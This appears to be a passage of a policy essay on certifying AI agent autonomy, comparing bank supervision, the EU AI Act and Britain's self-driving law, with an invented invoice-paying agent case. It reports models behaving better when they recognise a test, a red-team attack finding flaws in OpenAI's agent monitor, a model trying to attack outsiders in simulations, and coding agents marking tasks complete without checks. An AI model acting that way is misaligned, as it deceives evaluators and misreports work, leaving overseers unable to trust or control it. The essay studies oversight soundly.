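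METR's record counts against the stronger versions of this criticism. It twice publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports, disclosed the redactions, and reported the dropped check on computing power. But Raji's objection that the developers set the terms still applies. She credits METR with being open about its contract to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which she says lets everyone see how far OpenAI controlled the scope and the publication of findings. She calls an audit without consequences "audit washing".

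Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees American company auditors, points out that ordinary auditors also depend on clients who pay them. The law partly offsets this by holding auditors accountable for bad work. She adds that few people have the expertise to check both AI systems themselves and the procedures around them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

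Apollo argues that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators embedded in the company, whatever their legal powers. In its experiments, models behaved better when they recognised a test, so an evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model may be measuring only its test behaviour. An embedded evaluator can examine training records and how the company actually uses the model internally.

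There is also a practical case for giving evaluators access without enforcement powers. Albert Ziegler, whose company tests unreleased models, accepts that evaluators have no veto, but says they can force the developer to make an informed decision before a release. Evaluators can also find faults the developer missed. METR reports that one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected systems in use. METR has not verified the repairs, so for now the public has only the company's word, which is the same kind of assurance that SEC staff accepted from Bear Stearns.

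Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said in September that AI companies could not rely on an honour code for safety or judge their own work, and that Anthropic wanted to work out a solution with government.

### Proposals for legal powers

In the United States, the commitments have so far been mostly voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill that pledge. A company can meet the pledge with either a narrow or a broad agreement.

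Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have evaluators rated and then assigned, which would reduce developers' freedom to pick a friendly one. The Senate had a similar idea for rating agencies in 2010, and experimental evidence supports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

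The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that assignment alone would work. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them. And measuring chimney smoke takes far less specialised skill than evaluating an advanced AI model. If only three or four organisations can evaluate these models, assigning them at random will not make much difference to who does the evaluation.

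A later draft bill from Anthropic disappointed safety advocates. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) covers the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a much higher bar than a bank supervisor has to clear to limit a bank's growth. By the time the government can prove that a danger is imminent, there may be little time left to prevent it.

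The advocates considered this proposal weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. They also objected to wording that would override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Neither proposal had become law at that point.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, went much further. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it released it anyway. The bill would supply the missing power, but the department would need many more specialists to use it well.

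Congress could also use its existing subpoena power to obtain redacted evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic for the evidence METR could not publish, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena would give lawmakers that evidence, but it would be a single request, and most members of Congress would need someone like METR to interpret the answer.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the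 model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators for models with serious risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code.

These powers are the closest existing equivalent to a bank supervisor's, though the Commission doesn't station examiners inside developers. Its strongest threat is to remove a model from the market. That threat has less force when a company in California uses a model only to build its next one. METR found the acceleration in this kind of use.

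## What an approval of AI autonomy would contain

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but that power doesn't settle whether a particular company may let a particular agent pay its bills unsupervised. Bank supervisors make similarly specific decisions when they approve a model for one portfolio or one trading desk. Researchers have sketched what such an approval might look like for AI, and Britain has passed a law for self-driving vehicles.

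### The autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues propose a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. It covers one combination of AI model, instructions and tools, in one environment. The levels are easiest to follow with a clerk who works alongside the invoice agent:

- *Operator*: the clerk plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request.
- *Collaborator*: the two divide the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time.
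- *Consultant*: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for advice along the way.
- *Approver*: the agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password, or wants to do something that requires a signature.
- *Observer*: the clerk can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

To get a certificate, the developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the requested level. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. A government institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company could issue the certificate after running its own private tests. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate lapses and the developer has to apply again, though the issuer could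 handle minor updates faster.

An autonomy case doesn't have to show that the agent does its job well. An agent that always asks before paying could qualify even if it often asks to pay the wrong supplier. The levels are also too coarse for the invoice agent. The clerk is an approver whether the agent needs a signature for every payment or only for those above $5,000, so the company could remove most of its human checks without changing the agent's level.

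Testing the level is difficult too. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding more and more help until it succeeds often enough. But an agent working without help can fail because it stops to ask permission or because it goes ahead and gets the task wrong. Either failure could lead to a lower level, although only stopping to ask shows restraint.

### Permission and capability

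*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, where the writers work. Reviewers rate what a system can do on a scale of one to five, and this rating sets the most it can be allowed to do. They then choose how much to allow, on a second five-level scale, after considering how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it.

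Their permission scale makes a distinction the invoice company needs, between levels three and four. At level three, the agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or have other safeguards. At level four, people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay at level three or below.

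ExxonMobil runs two AI systems one level below the highest autonomy their rated abilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is in a well. The company can raise or lower either system's permitted autonomy without rating its abilities again.

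In this framework, the company that wants to use the system also judges the risk. Two Intel engineers, Khan and Kumar K S (2026), propose in *Soei* to tie permission more closely to evidence. Coding agents would earn each level of autonomy by meeting numerical targets and lose it automatically if their results got worse, for instance after a model upgrade.

Their pilot data suggest that agents are far from such targets. In 45 work sessions by one developer, agents marked 322 code-editing tasks as complete. For 58% of those tasks, the session logs contained no check between the edit and the agent marking the task complete. The proposed target for letting several agents build on one another's work is at most 5%. The 58% may be too high, because the logs miss any checks the developer made by hand outside the agent. But the pilot also counted checks that the code failed.

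### Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle may be able to drive itself safely and legally in some places but not others, so each authorisation lists the locations and circumstances it covers. It must also specify how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and whether someone in the vehicle must be able to take over.

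If the vehicle needs a person to take over, it must give them enough warning to prepare. It must keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if the person never responds.

One company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and it must be of good repute, competent and in good financial standing. The transport secretary can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the company breaks a requirement, or if the vehicle commits even one traffic offence or no longer meets the test everywhere it is allowed to drive. The secretary can also suspend an authorisation temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate. A public register lists every authorisation and the company behind it.

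Under the Act, officials can also demand documents, summon staff for interviews, and search premises with a warrant, powers that AI evaluators lack. Giving false information about safety carries up to five years in prison, or up to fourteen if accurate information would have revealed a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. The company may have to name a person responsible for its information. If that information is false, the named person commits the same offence unless they took all reasonable precautions.

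None of this has been fully tested yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first operational parts, for services such as self-driving taxis, have taken effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027. The safety standard was still undecided in June, when a government consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposed that vehicles should drive as safely as "careful and competent" people. That standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who drive tired, distracted or drunk.

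### An illustration: paying invoices without sign-off

The following case is invented. A food wholesaler uses an agent to prepare payments, and a clerk approves each one. The company now wants the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers by itself. Each quarter the company receives 10,000 such invoices for less than $500 and 5,000 for $500 to $5,000.

**The file.** The company and the developer apply together to an outside certifier. They submit:

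- the exact version of the AI model, its instructions and tools, and the payment software that enforces its limits
- the log of six months in which the agent prepared 30,000 payments and clerks checked them all
- a forecast of at most one reversible exception in 1,000 payments and one irreversible exception in 100,000
- a report by a validator who built neither the agent nor the payment software
- the name of a manager who answers for the accuracy of the file

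In those six months, clerks corrected 18 payments. They may have approved other wrong payments without looking closely, so the company had also planted 100 wrong payments, and the clerks caught 80 of them. If they caught the agent's own mistakes at the same rate, the agent made about 22 or 23 mistakes, a rate of 0.75 in 1,000. That supports the forecast for reversible exceptions. The log contains no mistake that would have been irreversible, but because clerks may miss a fifth of mistakes, this shows only that the rate of irreversible mistakes is below about 1 in 8,000. The forecast rate is less than a twelfth of that, which is too low for the log to confirm, so the certifier has to rely on limits to the damage.

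Under the approval's scope, a supplier counts as known if the company has paid it at least three times and its bank details haven't changed for 90 days. The agent can't add suppliers, change bank details or pass work to other agents. It can read only the records of the supplier it is paying. Payment software that the agent can't alter enforces these rules and a daily limit of $250,000.

During a trial of its first 30,000 payments, about nine months, the agent may pay only invoices under $500, up to a total of $50,000 a day. Supplier complaints and the monthly bank reconciliation should reveal many of the errors, and clerks recheck a random one in ten payments to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. If the trial produces no irreversible exception, the invoice limit rises to $5,000. One such exception extends the trial to 47,000 payments, which gives the same statistical assurance as 30,000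 with none.

**The thresholds.** The company counts exceptions in each block of 10,000 payments, with the zones worked out earlier for this agent:

| Exceptions in 10,000 payments | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 reversible | The agent continues |
| 15 to 23 reversible | The limit falls to $500 until the developer has explained every exception |
| 24 or more reversible | Clerks approve every payment |
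| 1 irreversible | Clerks approve payments of the same kind during an investigation |
| 2 or more irreversible | Clerks approve every payment |
| Any attempt to deceive someone or get round a limit | The company suspends the agent the same day |

If the agent's true rate is 0.75 in 1,000, it has about a 1% chance of leaving the green zone in any block. The last row applies after a single case, because splitting a $9,000 invoice in two to avoid the limit is a more serious sign than misreading a digit. Simple attempts to pay more than the limit, which the software refuses, have their own count and forecast.

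**The step down to human approval.** A bank that loses its model can switch to the regulators' formula at any time, but the wholesaler can return to human approval only if it still has the clerks to do it. Signing off 15,000 invoices a quarter at five minutes each takes about 20 hours of work a day, so the company must be able to call back two or three trained clerks from other duties. The approval requires a practice day each quarter with the agent switched off. Handing invoices over to clerks is easier than handing over control of a vehicle at speed, because most invoices can wait a few days.

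**Model updates.** A new version of the AI model first processes 10,000 invoices in parallel with the old one, which takes two months. Clerks decide every case where the two disagree and check a sample of the cases where they agree, in case both made the same mistake. The new version then starts its own trial on small invoices while the old version keeps paying larger invoices.

The AI needs about eleven months in all to earn the $5,000 payment limit. The developer will have released three newer versions by then, since major releases come about 110 days apart. The company will probably skip most of them, so its contract has to guarantee that the approved version stays available. If the developer retires that version early, clerks will have to handle the larger payments again.

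**Withdrawal.** The certifier cancels the approval if the file contained false statements, the company hid exceptions, or two blocks within a year reach 24 reversible exceptions. A private certifier has no legal power to make the company stop, but it could publish a register of approved agents, as the British law requires for vehicles. The company's bank could then refuse payment instructions from any agent not listed.

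### What could replace capital

The wholesaler's approval includes a penalty and a fallback, but nothing yet to pay for mistakes. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing for themselves, argue that AI has no equivalent of bank capital, for three reasons. First, capital and trading losses are both measured in money, while an agent may lose money, leak data and break a law at once. Second, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, while a clerk's review and a backup each help with only some harms. Third, money can make up for a financial loss, but it can't make a leaked file secret again.

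The seriousness of a harm is measured by multiplying its size by the share that nobody can recover. Suppose a wholesaler has a 60% chance of noticing a fraudulent payment in time and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting the money back. It can expect to recover 30% of the payment, so a $4,800 fraud costs it $3,360 on average. For a leaked file, the recoverable share is zero, however quickly someone notices the leak.

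Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model, only prevention, such as removing the agent's ability to take the action, can bring a large irreversible harm within acceptable limits, however much is spent on detection or repair. They assume that a reviewer can't stop the action beforehand, and acknowledge that the result weakens if a reviewer sometimes can. The wholesaler's clerks can stop an action beforehand, but they missed a fifth of the planted errors.

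Four candidates could do part of capital's job:

| | A $4,800 payment to a fraudster | A leak of every supplier's bank details | An attack on a hospital's network that kills patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Prevent it if a clerk must approve the payment and notices | Prevent it if the agent can't open the full list | Prevent it if the agent can't reach outside systems |
| Spending and access caps | Limit the loss to $5,000 | Limit how many records leak | Do little, since one connection may be enough |
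| Insurance | Pays in full | Pays for notices and lawsuits | Pays families, up to the policy limit |
| Liability | The company bears the loss | Suppliers can claim damages | May exceed everything the company owns |

*Narrower permissions* come closest to the capital multiplier, because the certifier can tighten them gradually as exceptions accumulate. They also penalize the company by taking up more of its clerks' time. The developer loses money only if its contract ties its fee to the permission, so the penalty may not reach the people who can fix the agent.

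*Caps* are easy to enforce, but a daily cap limits the total loss from a fault only if someone checks for faults every day. If a fault goes unnoticed for five working days, the wholesaler could lose $1.25 million.

*Insurance* works well for losses that strike companies one at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $250,000. If their losses are independent, about ten companies have a loss in a typical year, and a $2,500 premium from each company covers the average annual loss of $2.5 million. If one fault instead hits all of them once in a hundred years, the average is the same, but the insurer needs $250 million at once, which equals a century of premiums. The insurers that UBS relied on had the same weakness. An insurer may therefore exclude losses from shared faults, which are the ones a company is least able to foresee.

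*Liability* gives a company a reason to be careful if it can't blame the machine. The Dutch tax authority tried to blame the machine after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate, and that the data protection regulator rejected this argument. But legal responsibility often depends on what a company could foresee. The developer knows the model's faults and the company knows how it uses the agent, so neither may have foreseen the harm. Reed and colleagues add that a company creates evidence against itself by monitoring its agent closely, so it may prefer not to monitor it closely.

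The British vehicle law avoids part of this problem by naming the responsible company in advance and checking its finances. In the hospital attack, however, even a solvent company could pay only after people had died. An approval should therefore prevent such harms by denying the agent the access it would need to cause them, and use insurance and liability for losses that money can repair. Denying access is feasible for an invoice agent, which doesn't need to contact strangers' computers, but much harder for a research or coding agent whose work requires open internet access.

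### One model behind many approvals

A certifier could correctly approve the same agent at a thousand companies and still miss the risk that all thousand deployments fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that spreading work over more agents doesn't remove this risk if the agents share a model. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends on little more than the agents having a fault in common. They recommend limiting how much the economy depends on any one model.

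Using different models wouldn't remove the risk entirely. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, they can all make the same mistake even though they share no software. Companies also can't be expected to solve the problem separately, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to others. Each will therefore tend to spend too little on them.

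Reed and colleagues describe a similar danger in finance, where agents with overlapping training data could all sell at once without any agreement between their owners. They report that a British parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial sector by the end of 2026. They also expected Britain to designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to finance by then, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

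*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning scheme modelled on Basel III. It would cover the AI systems that developers use in-house and might later extend to released products. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government clearing house. Expert groups would respond using plans prepared in advance.

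The clearing house would also look for links between developers, such as shared training data, cloud providers or software tools. For example, it would raise an alert if the same method of getting round safety restrictions worked on two developers' systems within one reporting period, a pattern neither developer could easily see alone.

The scheme's other half sets "buffers". Despite the name, these are mostly operational controls, such as cutting a system off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or ordering more audits. Their size depends partly on a risk score:

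Score = training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. Better evidence from testing lowers the buffer, and the scheme gives more credit to testers with more access. An hour of testing with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour of sending it questions from outside.

The score depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. If one assessor gives a system 0.5 for autonomy and 0.4 for reach, and another gives it 0.8 and 0.6, the second score is 2.4 times the first. That is not far from the threefold gap between banks' models in 2013. Mehta anticipates this problem and suggests standard tables for assigning the factors, which would work like the output floor for banks.

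A deeper problem is that the scheme measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's most advanced system. If every developer doubled its systems' autonomy, the systems' autonomy factors would stay the same. The score could therefore understate an industry-wide build-up, though rising compute and a separate index of capability growth would reflect some of it.

The reporting half looks more useful for now, because it can start before anyone agrees on a formula. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because, Mehta notes, neither of the American agencies he has in mind can require reports. He also warns that a government could use the scheme to spy on or coerce developers, and he wants legal limits on how it uses the data.

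### Objections to certifying autonomy

Banks and their supervisors agree on what a loss is, but there is no agreed measure of the harm an AI system does. A narrow approval can partly avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of failure and comparing the agent with people who do the same work. For example, if clerks make two mistakes in 1,000 invoices, an agent that makes one is an improvement.

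The British vehicle standard relies on a similar comparison, but even there people disagree about the benchmark. *Automated vehicles* reports that 56% of respondents to an earlier consultation supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. An agent that can do almost anything on a computer may have no human counterpart and no list of failures to count, which is a good reason not to give it a general approval.

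Critics can also point out that developers release models faster than anyone can review them. The wholesaler can stay with an approved version, and automatic demotion protects it between reviews. But an older version isn't always safer. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than its successor did. A certifier therefore needs the power to order an early replacement, with the new version limited to small payments until it has its own record.

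The risk of false comfort is a harder objection to answer. Reed and colleagues fear that the EU's detailed AI rules will turn compliance into box-ticking, in which a regulator confirms that a test took place without asking whether it made anyone safer. Mehta raises the same objection to his own scheme, which might copy the appearance of bank regulation without the conditions that make it work. He replies that the scores are provisional and that pilot exercises should test and correct them.

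That reply is reasonable for a pilot, but people tend to relax once they have an official number. The SEC's staff relaxed while Bear Stearns' capital ratio stayed above 10%. A register could reduce this danger by publishing each agent's latest count, such as 14 exceptions in 10,000 payments, with the date and version. Customers learn more from that entry than from a valid certificate alone.

Certification may also favour large firms, because much of its cost is fixed. If clerks cost $30 an hour, the wholesaler's agent saves clerks' time worth about $150,000 a year, so an approval that costs $50,000 a year is worthwhile. A business with a tenth of the invoices would save only $15,000 and would have to keep using clerks. Mehta suggests lighter requirements for small developers, free compliance software and grants.

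The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* suggests another remedy, because it allows officials to authorise a whole type of vehicle at once. A developer could likewise get one approval for its invoice agent, and each small business would only have to show that its own setting fits the approval. This would cut the cost sharply, but it would also put more businesses on the same model, which would increase the loss if that model failed everywhere at once. A certifier could limit how many businesses rely on one type, though some would then have to choose a product with a shorter track record.
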